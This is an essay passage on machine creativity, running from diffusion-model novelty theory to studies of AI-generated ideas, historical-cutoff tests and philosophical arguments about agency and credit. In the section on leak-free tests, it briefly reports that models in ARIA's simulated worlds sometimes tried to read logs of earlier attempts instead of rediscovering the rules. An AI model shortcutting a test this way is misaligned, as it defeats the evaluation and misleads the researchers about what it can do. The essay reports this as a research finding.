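Deutsch's view led to a proposed test for machines. According to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was speaking on stage in Berlin on 24 September 2025 when his host brought Deutsch into the conversation from Oxford. They were discussing artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can think as broadly as a person. Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could tell the story of how it did so, including why it had chosen that problem. Asked whether that would convince him, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according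 to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

Altman's test required more than the solution. Deutsch wanted the story as well because he thinks people show that they are general intelligences through their own histories, which include what they decided mattered. A machine that solved the problem because someone told it to would have shown that it could find an extraordinary idea, but not that it could choose an aim.

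Quantum gravity is an odd problem to use for this purpose, since physicists have said for decades that it is among the most important in their field. A machine trained on their writing could name it as a worthy problem without any judgment of its own. It would be more impressive if the machine noticed a problem that nobody had thought worth solving, as Einstein did when he questioned what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time.

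An explanation for choosing a problem would also need checking, because anyone can make up a good reason afterwards, and even honest accounts change. Orville Wright later remembered his brother saying in 1901 that people would not fly for a thousand years, but Wilbur himself recalled saying only that it wouldn't happen in their lifetime. The letters and notebooks the brothers wrote as they worked are better evidence of what they were trying to do. Similarly, a machine's record of the problems it considered and dropped would be better evidence than its own account of why it chose one.

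## How machines trained on data produce something new

Choosing a problem may be the hardest part of invention, but a more basic question is how machines that learn from examples can produce anything that was not among them. For one kind of image generator, two physicists have answered this precisely enough to predict individual pictures it produces.

These generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to pictures and adjust a neural network until it can estimate each original from its noisy version, at every level of noise from a light speckle to complete static. To make a picture, the model starts from static and removes a little noise at a time.

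### Why an optimal learner would only copy

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that a network that did this perfectly could never make anything new. Write y for a noisy picture and x₁ to xₙ for the training pictures. The best estimate of the original, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is a weighted average of the training pictures. The weight of each is its posterior probability:

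P(xᵢ | y) = P(y | xᵢ) ÷ (the sum of P(y | xⱼ) over all the training pictures)

This is Bayes' rule with the same prior for every training picture. When the noise is heavy, many training pictures are about equally probable, and their average is a blur. As the noise decreases, the generated picture drifts slightly closer to one of them. That one becomes more probable, which pulls the generated picture even closer, until it is an exact copy.

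This is an example of the first premise of Deutsch's argument. Every picture outside the training set has a prior of zero, so no amount of updating can make its probability positive. But real diffusion models often make pictures that are far from anything they trained on. They must therefore be doing their training task imperfectly, and Kamb and Ganguli wanted to know how those errors could be so useful.

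### Two limits that make new pictures possible

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which have two built-in limits. The first is locality, which means that the network computes the change to each pixel using only the pixels in a small window around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that the network treats all positions alike, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

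They then worked out the best estimate that any network with these limits could make. It still follows Bayes' rule, but separately for each pixel, and the hypotheses are small patches of the training pictures instead of whole pictures. Each pixel moves towards the central pixels of the patches that best match its own window. With equivariance alone, the model could only copy a training picture and shift it. With locality alone, it could combine parts of different pictures, but each part would have to stay where it was in the original. With both limits, it can put any patch anywhere.

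Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. White pixels have the value 1 and black pixels −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The natural logarithm of the odds in favour of white is half the sum of the noisy values. If a noisy picture has 100 pixels that average 0.2, the sum is 20 and the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. An optimal learner would turn the whole picture white. But a 3 × 3 patch in one corner may happen to average −1. Its sum is −9, so a learner that uses only this patch to set the patch's middle pixel gets odds of about 90 to 1 in favour of black. That pixel turns black while pixels elsewhere turn white.

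Kamb and Ganguli prove that every pixel in the finished pictures is black or white and has the same colour as most of the 3 × 3 patch around it. A picture 32 pixels wide meets this condition if it consists of 16 vertical stripes, each two pixels wide and either black or white. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such pictures, and all but two of them are new.

To test the theory on real networks, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to a trained network, then compared the resulting images. They used small images of handwritten digits, clothes, faces, and everyday objects and animals. The median r², which measures how much of the variation between pixels the formula predicted, was roughly 0.9 or higher for every set. They took only the width of the window at each stage from the trained networks, which starts wide and shrinks as the noise is removed. No model of human invention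 predicts individual creations this accurately. Jern and Kemp could predict how the crystals that students invented would vary, but not which crystal a particular student would make next.

The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. By the late stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so the number of legs elsewhere doesn't affect the pixels that form one trouser leg. The model recombines familiar parts into something new without checking whether the whole makes sense.

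The theory works less well for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets every part of a picture influence every other part and that most current image generators use. For one such network, the theory's predictions matched the pictures with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that copies optimally. The network often seemed to form a coherent object out of the patchwork that the theory predicted. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) extended the approach to more powerful networks and reported median values of about 0.85 to 0.93, but only early in training. The match was best after 10 to 30 passes through the training pictures and then slowly declined. So it is still partly unclear how a fully trained modern generator produces something new.

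### Where the limits come from

Hunt and colleagues also worked out when copying stops, which depends on how much information a noisy window carries about which training picture it came from. If that amount exceeds the logarithm of the number of training pictures, the learner can single out one picture and will copy it. Otherwise it has to blend several. With 50,000 training pictures, the threshold is about 15.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

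They also trained networks on two sets of pictures with no pictures in common. Early in training, networks from the two sets turned the same starting noise into nearly identical pictures. This is good evidence against copying, because the new picture must come from patterns the two sets share rather than from any particular training image.

The limits therefore act as a prior. Xu and Tenenbaum showed that a learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior would never apply a word to anything new. The optimal denoiser similarly cannot produce anything new without the limits, which amount to assuming that distant parts of a picture are fairly independent and that whatever appears in one place could appear in another. These assumptions also make learning manageable. A picture of 32 × 32 black or white pixels can take 2¹⁰²⁴ forms, which no training set could cover, but a 3 × 3 patch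 can take only 512. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) finds the same effect in models that choose each element from a fixed list of values.

Engineers may not have to build in both assumptions, however. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that locality comes mainly from the training pictures. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so even a very simple denoiser that uses only the correlations between pixels ends up relying on nearby ones. When the pictures are all faces lined up in the same position, it relies on a quite different pattern of pixels that is no longer local. Researchers can even change which pixels a network relies on by editing its training pictures in ways nobody would notice, according to a November 2026 survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion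 Models*. The survey adds that the most accurate formula so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's with locality estimated from the data.

So the network learns part of its prior, as Jern and Kemp's learner did when it inferred from known species how much a new one was likely to differ. Something still has to stop the network from fitting its training pictures perfectly. In Lukoianov and colleagues' simple denoiser, the restriction to correlations does this. In larger networks, the architecture, the length of training or both may do it.

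### More than predicting the next word

Language models produce text by sampling too. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The user can raise the temperature, which gives less likely tokens a better chance, as in the search models.

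In the first stage of training, these probabilities estimate how existing text continues. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, something scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the network to make high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from people, from another model or from a program that checks the answer. One common version includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The ideal result then gives each answer a probability proportional to

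P(answer) × e^(w × score)

where P(answer) is its probability before reinforcement learning, and w is larger when the penalty is weaker. This is the formula that Collins and colleagues fitted to the board games people invented, with the score in place of fun. A language model from 2026 still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what has earned high scores as well as what people usually write. It may also work through a problem at length, run programs and abandon attempts that fail before it gives an answer, so one answer can be the result of a long search.

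### Comparing people's ideas with models' ideas

*Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared drawings by 27 visual artists, 26 other people and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL. The people all started from the same 12 abstract shapes, imagined pictures based on them and drew one. The model worked from the same shapes, with either a basic prompt alone or a basic prompt plus one of the participants' ideas. Then 255 people rated the drawings for originality, vividness and three other qualities without knowing who or what had made them.

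The artists did best, with a combined score 0.42 above the non-artists, 0.51 above the model with human ideas and 0.97 above the model on its own. The small gap between the non-artists and the model with human ideas was not statistically significant. The model seems to have drawn about as well as an ordinary person once someone gave it an idea, which suggests that much of its shortfall was in generating ideas. But the study doesn't show that machines in general are short of visual ideas. The model, Stable Diffusion XL, dates from 2023, and the researchers didn't test whether a language model could have supplied ideas as good as the participants'. They had also trained the model further on the participants' drawings, which should have made its results look more human.

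When OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same drawings, it gave higher scores overall. It too ranked the model working on its own last, but otherwise it hardly distinguished people's work from the model's. This is a problem for the many studies that use one model to judge another.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, ran a far larger study of scientific ideas. They took the puzzle and background from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, left out the hypotheses, and asked 26 language models to propose some. They then invited the papers' authors to rate the models' ideas, and 5,259 scientists gave usable ratings.

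The study found that hypotheses from the 19 models that answer straight away were much alike, while those from the seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as varied as the human authors' hypotheses. Both types of model rarely proposed that something would have no effect. Human authors did this in 0.8% of papers, and in 90.6% of those cases no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that this may come from the training data, since scientists publish positive findings far more often than negative ones.

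The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so the study doesn't show whether people or models had better ideas. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how probable it seemed as on how novel it seemed. Language models acting as judges again favored the models' hypotheses. One gave them 7.30 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, and another gave them 6.67 and 4.36.

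In a third study, *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (November 2026), Xu, Zou and colleagues applied Campbell's theory to AI research agents to find out how to get less predictable ideas from a model. They gave five language models 12 scientific tasks, such as forecasting neuron activity and planning a spacecraft's path. The models sometimes got the full description of a task and sometimes only a summary that left out much of it. The researchers ran the code for each proposal to see how well it worked, and scored its creativity with Simonton's formula, which multiplies originality, utility and non-obviousness.

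An idea's originality score depended on how rarely the same model proposed it. Each model made 112 proposals for each task and amount of information. An idea that appeared once scored 1, an idea that appeared eight times scored about 0.56, and an idea that appeared all 112 times would have scored 0. The score directly measures how often a model repeats itself, but an idea that is rare for the model could still be common in the literature.

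The best 1% of proposals averaged 0.53 for creativity when the prompt gave less information and 0.46 when the same prompt included the full description. With less information, average originality rose from 0.93 to 0.96 and average non-obviousness from 0.61 to 0.71. The gain in usefulness is less certain, because the most useful 1% averaged 0.57 with less information and 0.52 with the full description, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. One older prompting method scored only 0.12 for creativity but 0.53 for usefulness. The methods differed much more in how unusual their ideas were than in how useful their best ideas were.

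For the second stage, Xu and colleagues trained a model to screen ideas, using 40,733 earlier proposals for the same tasks and their results. When it threw out half of a new batch, it kept 82% of the most useful 5%, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. Language models without this training did worse, even when shown the results of similar proposals. In this case experience mattered more for choosing among ideas than for coming up with them. However, a language model also judged how obvious each idea was. Bao and colleagues' findings give some reason to distrust such judgments, though Xu and colleagues did check theirs against experts with PhD-level training.

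### What machines discovered in 2026

In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerned how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs. Erdős knew of somewhat better arrangements, but conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nobody had refuted this before, so the AI can't have copied the answer from its training data, and the result was historically new in Boden's sense. But mathematics suits search unusually well. Erdős had already stated the problem, and mathematicians can check a disproof step by step, so a search for one has a clear standard of success, which inventing a board game lacks.

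According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about a report in *Nature*, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considered this result a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and did not simply try every possibility. But he thought that it had still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and that Einstein's breakthroughs were different. This isn't enough to distinguish them, since most of the ingredients of special relativity were also in the literature. Einstein differed in changing the meaning of "at the same time", and the AI's small abstractions would have to do something similar to count as transformational in Boden's sense.

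The larger complaint is that models answer questions but don't found new fields. King (2026) helped build the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by planning and running its own experiments, and is optimistic about automating research in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. But King thinks people are still better at telling important questions from merely solvable ones. King also says nobody has yet worked out how a machine could change its own language and invent concepts its designers hadn't given it, which is the problem Lenat worked on with EURISKO.

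In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can generalise from examples and are quickly learning to prove theorems, but can't make the leap from experience to new axioms. Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein had very little data to generalise from, and he couldn't have deduced the theory's axioms, because deduction starts from axioms.

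The disproof of Erdős's conjecture doesn't refute Zahavy's argument, because the disproof starts from established axioms. But the argument shows only that a new theory needs a step that is neither generalising from examples nor deduction, not that a language model can't take that step. Proposing an explanation for a puzzle is such a step, and the models in Bao and colleagues' study did it thousands of times. Experiments will have to determine whether models can do it well enough to produce something like general relativity.

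### Physics as it stood in 1911

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew in 1911, then testing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Today's models were trained on text about the theory, so they can't be used to test whether a model could have come up with it independently. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing the same for other breakthroughs, for example by giving a system only what was available before special relativity.

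The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity and proposed that someone in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. A model would still have to connect gravity to the curvature of spacetime and find the right equations, but some of the hardest conceptual changes would already be in its training data. The examiners would also know the answer, which they wouldn't in the test that Sam Altman put to Deutsch.

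Several people have since trained models on old texts. According to Zhang, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained one on texts from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla told it about effects that physicists could already observe, and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers failed, imitating the style of old physics books.

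It is also difficult to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, add that it correctly named the American president in 1936. Later knowledge can get in through library stamps, modern introductions and wrong dates in old books, and through the modern models that developers often use to teach an old one to hold a conversation. For their own model, which stops at 1913, Luo and colleagues removed as much of this material as they could. They also trained it to follow instructions using answers made up almost entirely of words from the old documents.

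Their results suggest that a model like this isn't yet ready for Hassabis's test. It got 43% of a set of easy multiple-choice school science questions right, while a smaller modern model got 77%. Only 0.13% of its training text comes from Royal Society papers, and all of the text is in English, whereas Einstein wrote his papers in German. If such a model failed to discover general relativity, we would learn little about what statistical learners can do in principle.

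Another way to prevent leaks is to test models on invented physics. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, has built simulated worlds with hidden rules that models have to work out by experiment. Even so, when its researchers left logs of earlier attempts where the models could reach them, the models sometimes tried to read the logs instead of rediscovering the rules.

Mullainathan and colleagues tested something similar with a model that had learned to predict orbits. They gave it several imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would recover the law of gravity. According to Zhang, it produced a different incorrect law for each system. Like the image generators that put three legs on a pair of trousers, it had learned patterns that worked locally without learning how they fit together. This supports Zahavy's worry, but only for one model, which was built to predict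 orbits and not to look for simple laws.

### How much people and models learn from

Models also learn from far more words than people do. If Einstein heard or read 30,000 words a day from birth, he would have taken in about 350 million by 1911, when he was 32. English text averages roughly three words for every four tokens, so the model in *Introducing talkie* trained on about 200 billion words, more than 500 times as many. Luo and colleagues' model trained on about 40 billion words, more than 100 times Einstein's total. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is around 30,000 times his total.

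Counting words leaves out most of what a person learns from. Einstein had also spent 32 years seeing, moving and handling things, and had inherited a brain that evolution shaped for the physical world. The comparison may also be unfair to machines, because their training has to take the place of evolution and childhood as well as schooling. A trained language model can often learn to use a made-up word from a few examples, as the students in Xu and Tenenbaum's study did with photographs of Dalmatians.

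If people learn by inference from so little, they must start with strong expectations about the world, and a statistical theory of human creativity has to specify them. A model can start with weaker expectations and learn the rest from enormous amounts of text. Lake and colleagues' model of handwritten characters started with strong ones, in the form of built-in pen strokes, and could learn a new character from a single drawing. The neural networks that did worse at the time had far less built in. So even if people and machines both invent by drawing on learned probabilities, they may learn those probabilities in quite different ways, and evidence about how a machine came up with an idea is weak evidence about how a person would.

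## What the account implies about crediting machines with creativity

Two short arguments start from the fact that some machines work statistically, and reach opposite conclusions about whether those machines are creative.

### What a shared method can show

The argument in the machines' favour runs as follows:

1. Human creativity is statistical inference.
2. Some machines perform statistical inference.
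3. So those machines are creative.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Even if all creativity is statistical inference, some statistical inference may not be creative, and a spam filter is a clear example. Suppose that 40% of someone's email is spam, and that the word "lottery" appears in 5% of the spam and 0.1% of everything else. For a message containing the word, Bayes' rule gives

0.4 × 0.05 ÷ (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.001) = 0.97

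so the filter puts the message in the junk folder. It has followed Bayes' rule more exactly than any child learning "fep", but it hasn't come up with anything.

One could repair the argument by describing the method more fully. Perhaps anything that proposes new things from learned probabilities, judges them, and so arrives at something valuable is creative. A language model searching for a proof fits this description and a spam filter doesn't. But the words "new" and "valuable" mostly determine what this description counts as creative. Someone who accepts the standard definition of creativity could already call the model creative because of the proof, whether or not people think statistically. Anyone who thinks the standard definition leaves something out will think the repaired description does too.

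The argument also depends on which version of the statistical claim is true. If a probabilistic model merely fits what people come up with, people and machines may share only the pattern of their results. If the mind samples and searches, people and machines share a kind of process, though they may search different spaces and judge by different standards. If the reductive claim is true and creativity needs nothing else, some possible machine would be creative, since machines can sample and search. That still wouldn't show that any existing machine has the right probabilities or standards.

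The argument against the machines is just as short:

1. Machines only do statistics.
2. Nothing that only does statistics is creative.
3. So machines are not creative.

This argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. If the reductive claim is right, people are creative and only do statistics, which contradicts the second premise, that nothing that only does statistics is creative. If the reductive claim is wrong, people have some further ingredient, and the critic has to say what it is and show that machines lack it, which calling their processing "statistics" doesn't do by itself.

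Franceschelli and Musolesi make a careful version of this argument in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (April 2026). They accept that AI agents make things that are new, surprising and valuable, but doubt that agents can do what Boden calls transformation. They doubt that even an agent that writes its own tools can change the rules it works by, because a language model writes the tools, and they argue that a probabilistic model of human language can't depart from what already exists in that way.

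Being a probabilistic model doesn't rule this out, however. A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every sequence of tokens, including descriptions of ideas that nobody has had. But such an idea must also be likely enough to turn up, and something must then recognise that it is good. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow that reinforcement learning might push a model away from what it learned from people. Their claim is therefore a prediction about current systems, and they suggest what would refute it, such as a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented style of art or a new non-Euclidean geometry. They wrote before Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but a proof from established axioms wouldn't by itself meet their standard.

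### Whether explaining an idea stops it being creative

Another argument counts against people and machines alike:

1. A creative idea must be genuinely new.
2. An idea that science can explain by its causes is not genuinely new.
3. So an idea that science can explain is not creative.

To many people, a language model's poem starts to look like a trick once they learn that the model draws one token at a time. A complete Bayesian theory of the mind would make human poems look like tricks too.

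Kant defined genius as the inborn talent that "gives the rule to art". Lesser artists could extract rules from a genius's work afterwards, Kant said, but the genius had followed none and couldn't say where the ideas came from. He denied that Newton was a genius because Newton could explain how he reached his results and others could learn the method. The philosopher Carl Hausman later extended the idea beyond art. He held that nobody could have predicted a creative product from earlier events, even in principle, and that explaining everything by causes is a way of "denying that there is anything new under the sun".

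Kronfeldner (2017), in *Explaining creativity*, replies that this view faces a dilemma because it identifies creativity with freedom from causes. If everything people do has natural causes, then nobody has ever been creative. If people are free from causes in Hausman's sense, then presumably everyone is, and they have the same freedom when they vote in an election. Either way, the view can't distinguish Einstein's work from an ordinary act like voting.

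On Kronfeldner's own account, a creative person needs to be independent of only two kinds of cause. Originality means the person didn't copy the idea from an existing example, so Newton and Leibniz could both be creative in inventing the calculus. Spontaneity means the idea goes beyond what the person already knew and doesn't come from following a routine. Both come in degrees, and both are compatible with the idea having causes, as Kronfeldner had already argued in *Creativity naturalized* (2009).

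Her example is Kekulé's discovery that benzene is a ring. Kekulé reported that he dozed off by the fire and dreamed of atoms twisting like snakes, until one snake seized its own tail. Historians doubt the story, so Kronfeldner uses it only as an illustration. Kekulé had studied architecture, which may have trained his visual imagination, and he might have seen snakes in a zoo. These would be causes of the idea, but they wouldn't make it less creative, because they had nothing to do with benzene. The idea would be less creative if he had copied the ring from another chemist.

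Boden's concept of transformation also provides an answer to Hausman, because a transformational idea was impossible only under the old rules. Schoenberg's music broke the rules of tonal harmony without breaking any law of nature, so it could have had ordinary causes.

If Kronfeldner is right, engineers' understanding of how a machine works doesn't count against its creativity. The relevant questions are whether it copied and whether it followed a routine. Kamb and Ganguli can predict a diffusion model's pictures very accurately from the noise it starts with. The pictures are not copies, so they have some originality, and the random noise is an influence from outside the task, a little like Kekulé's snakes. But the model makes every picture by the same procedure, so it shows little spontaneity. An agent that gives up one approach to a problem and devises another arguably shows more.

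Kronfeldner also warns that a theory can be consistent with causation and still explain nothing. If "blind variation" only means that people make mistakes on the way to good ideas, it redescribes creativity without explaining it, like the claim that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Statistical theories have the same problem if they state only that people draw ideas from a distribution. Jern and Kemp's model avoids this by specifying how experience shapes the distribution.

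She suspects that creative thinking uses the same processes as other thinking, such as retrieving memories, drawing analogies, combining concepts and dropping assumptions, and differs in how many of them interact and how quickly. If so, there is no special process that machines must lack, and critics need to name something more ordinary that is missing, which for most of the philosophers among them is agency.

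### Why some philosophers require an agent

*Creativity Reconsidered* quotes an example from the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but Gaut says the visitor wasn't creative, because the result was pure luck. A tree isn't creative either when it grows an elegant canopy, because it has no beliefs or desires and so doesn't act at all. Gaut concludes that a creator needs "flair", which means having a purpose, understanding the subject, using judgment about when its rules apply, and evaluating the work along the way.

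Paul and Stokes defend a broader version of the condition with three arguments, none of which they consider conclusive alone. One concerns how people justify calling something creative. If a friend asks what is creative about Jackson Pollock's *White Light*, an admirer will probably describe how Pollock worked. He laid the canvas on the floor, dripped and threw the paint, and wanted the picture to express his gestures.

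Another argument is based on how we use the word "creative". It sounds like nonsense to call a sunset creative, and someone who said that *Guernica* was creative but nobody was responsible for it would seem not to understand the word. Paul and Stokes explain this by saying that "creative" is a term of praise, and we praise only those who are responsible for what they do.

Finally, they imagine a world whose inhabitants make useful tools and beautiful objects by instinct, as easily as we breathe. They think this world would contain no creativity, because nobody in it makes anything intentionally.

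The Pollock example shows that we care how a thing was made, but we could also describe how a machine worked, including what it tried and why it changed its approach. The imaginary world is a poor test because its inhabitants not only lack intentions but also never struggle, fail or revise. Perhaps we deny that they are creative because they never have to search. If they had no intentions but tried many designs, found that most of them broke, and improved the rest, it would be much less clear that their world contained no creativity. That process is also closer to what an AI research agent does.

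In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard tries to explain why creativity should need an agent. On her account, creativity is successful exploration, which only agents can undertake. Explorers set out on purpose, follow no fixed route or formula, and succeed only if they discover something new to them. Creativity, on this view, comes in degrees and always brings some knowledge or understanding.

This gives Brainard an answer to people who deny that creative things must have value. In 1933 Nikola Tesla proposed a camera that would photograph thoughts, assuming that thoughts form images on the retina. The idea was useless, but Tesla came to understand what would be possible if the assumption were true. Even an ingenious murderer learns something, though this doesn't make the murders less wrong.

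Brainard denies that current AI models are fully creative, on the grounds that they lack agency. She doesn't argue that they follow a formula, because she isn't sure that a system such as AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, does so. On her view, whether a machine could be fully creative depends on what agency requires. An AI agent that tries one route to a proof, meets an obstacle and takes another seems to do much of what explorers do. It is less clear whether the agent gains any understanding. If only the mathematicians who read the proof understand anything, the machine is more like an instrument they use than a colleague. But if the agent uses what it found in one step to choose the next, that is at least something like learning.

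### Intention as evidence of ability

In *Creativity Reconsidered*, first posted in January 2026, James Pearson, Matthew Dennis and Marc Cheong argue for dropping the requirement that a creator consciously intend to make something. They also try to explain why intentions seem to matter so much.

Part of their case is that people increasingly call AI creative. They counted how often the phrase "creative AI" appeared in books and news articles up to 2022 and found a sharp rise. This is weak evidence, as they largely accept, because some of those writers may have been denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean software for creative work, as "creative industries" means a group of businesses. And even if people now use the word differently, they could be mistaken.

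Pearson and his colleagues explain Gaut's spilled paint more persuasively. They say we call people creative when we think something about how they are organised would let them produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. The clumsy visitor almost certainly couldn't do it again. Since we can't observe this ability directly, we infer it from signs. A stated intention and an ability to explain the work afterwards are good signs. Others are repeated success, results that are neither formulaic nor random, adapting to obstacles, and knowing that someone designed the system for the purpose. None of these is necessary, so Pearson and his colleagues would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it couldn't explain how or why.

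Bayes' rule shows why repetition is such strong evidence. Suppose that only one box in 10,001 has the ability, that a box with it produces a masterpiece half the time, and that any other box does so by luck once in a thousand tries. A masterpiece is then 500 times as likely from a box with the ability. After one masterpiece, the odds that the box has the ability rise from 1:10,000 to 1:20, a probability of about 5%. After two in a row, the odds are 25:1, a probability of about 96%.

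Someone who made only one great thing can still have the ability to make others. Emily Brontë published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but she planned it and solved many problems in writing it, which is good evidence that she could have written another.

The theory is closer to its rivals than it looks. Pearson and his colleagues require a creative system to be directed at goals, and they call any such system an "agent". They therefore agree with Paul and Stokes that luck isn't enough for creativity. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the creator must be responsible for the work. This is because Pearson and his colleagues think that calling a machine creative expresses approval without implying that it deserves praise. They also reject the requirement that a creator be conscious of its goals.

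Franceschelli and Musolesi take a middle position by distinguishing two senses of "creativity." They say AI agents have some "functionalist" creativity, which depends on what the agents produce, but lack "ontological" creativity, which depends on the process and the creator. In their view, agents have no interest in a task for its own sake, don't keep learning from experience after training, and have no real intentions. They doubt that anything could have intentions without being conscious. Distinguishing the two senses avoids a dispute over the word but leaves open which sense we should use when we give credit.

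### Hard cases for the agency condition

Evolution is the clearest case of invention without an agent. It has produced wings separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, without intending any of them. Gaut's condition implies that evolution isn't creative. Currie and Turner's *Creativity Without Agency* uses evolutionary examples to explore how we could deny that creativity requires an agent who deserves praise or blame, and Boden has also been willing to call evolution creative. Pearson and his colleagues want to call it creative too, because it has succeeded so often. But they also call evolution blind, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement that a creative system be directed at goals. They treat "directed at goals" as meaning "not random", but natural selection has no goal even though it isn't random.

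Kronfeldner points out a difference between evolution and human thinking. Tall trees don't make mutations for longer necks more likely, but knowing about a problem makes relevant ideas more likely. Language models are like people in this respect, because both the prompt and their training make relevant proposals more likely. So someone who denies that evolution is creative because its variations are undirected can't use that reason to deny that language models are creative.

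Dreamed ideas show that agency can't mean control over the idea. If Kekulé's story is true, he didn't decide to dream of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Gaut accepts that a creator can't know in advance both exactly what the result will be and exactly how to reach it, because then there would be nothing left to create. The agency must come before and after the idea. Kekulé had been working on the structure of benzene, and he recognised that a ring would solve the problem. A machine could also work on a problem, produce an idea through a partly random process, and recognise that it helps. If Kekulé was creative and the machine wasn't, the difference must lie in how he worked on the problem or recognised the answer.

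Recognition also matters when a discovery begins with an accident. Charles Goodyear had spent years trying to stop rubber from melting in hot weather when, in 1839, some rubber mixed with sulphur touched a hot stove and charred instead of melting. He saw what this meant and worked out how to make the treatment reliable. If Gaut's visitor had spilled the paint, an artist who saw the canvas and developed a way of painting from it could still deserve credit.

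The same reasoning can give credit to the person using a machine. Someone who asks an image generator for 200 pictures and picks out the only good one has done much of the evaluating, whereas an agent that tests its own proposals and keeps the best has done the evaluating itself. Pearson and his colleagues reject the idea that all the credit belongs to the people who built or prompted the system, because they usually can't foresee what it will make. But lack of foresight doesn't settle who deserves credit, because Goodyear didn't foresee the charred rubber either. It also matters who was looking for a solution and who recognised it.

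People often get their goals from someone else. Michelangelo painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling because a pope commissioned it. The engineer Paul MacCready said he took up human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay off his debts, and his aircraft won the prize in 1977. Rewards can also make people more creative. In a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students thought of more creative titles for short stories when the experimenters offered them money. Psychologists had earlier thought that rewards make people less creative, partly because children who expected a prize produced less creative drawings.

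Gaut adds that motives play a different role in creativity than in virtue. We conclude that someone who gave to charity only to impress people wasn't really generous. We may admire a painter less for making a beautiful picture only to become famous, but we don't deny that they were creative. So it can't count against a machine that its users chose the problem, or that it has no love of the subject. A defender of the agency condition can still say that MacCready had his own reason for adopting the goal, which was to pay his debts. It is much harder to say whether a machine has any reasons of its own.

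### A poem by a person and a poem by a machine

In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Keith Holyoak (2025), a cognitive psychologist and poet, compares one of his poems with one by a language model. His poem, "The Sifter", began with a line from the television series *The Leopard*, in which a dying prince says that he must search the ashes of his mistakes for a few golden specks of happiness. Holyoak was 75, his house had recently burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of the town. He decided to write the poem within minutes of hearing the line, and it took him three and a half months. The day after he finished, he gave the prince's words to OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked for a poem of the same length, which it produced in less than half a minute.

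His poem alternates between formal rhymed stanzas and short, plain fragments of memory, including one about sea grass he had seen in Sweden and another about his newborn son looking him in the eye. GPT-5 wrote regular rhyming couplets about regret and hope. Holyoak showed both poems to a senior poet and critic and to an award-winning young poet, without saying who wrote which. Both poets identified the machine's poem. The younger called it unoriginal and bland, and the older called it a closed system of platitudes.

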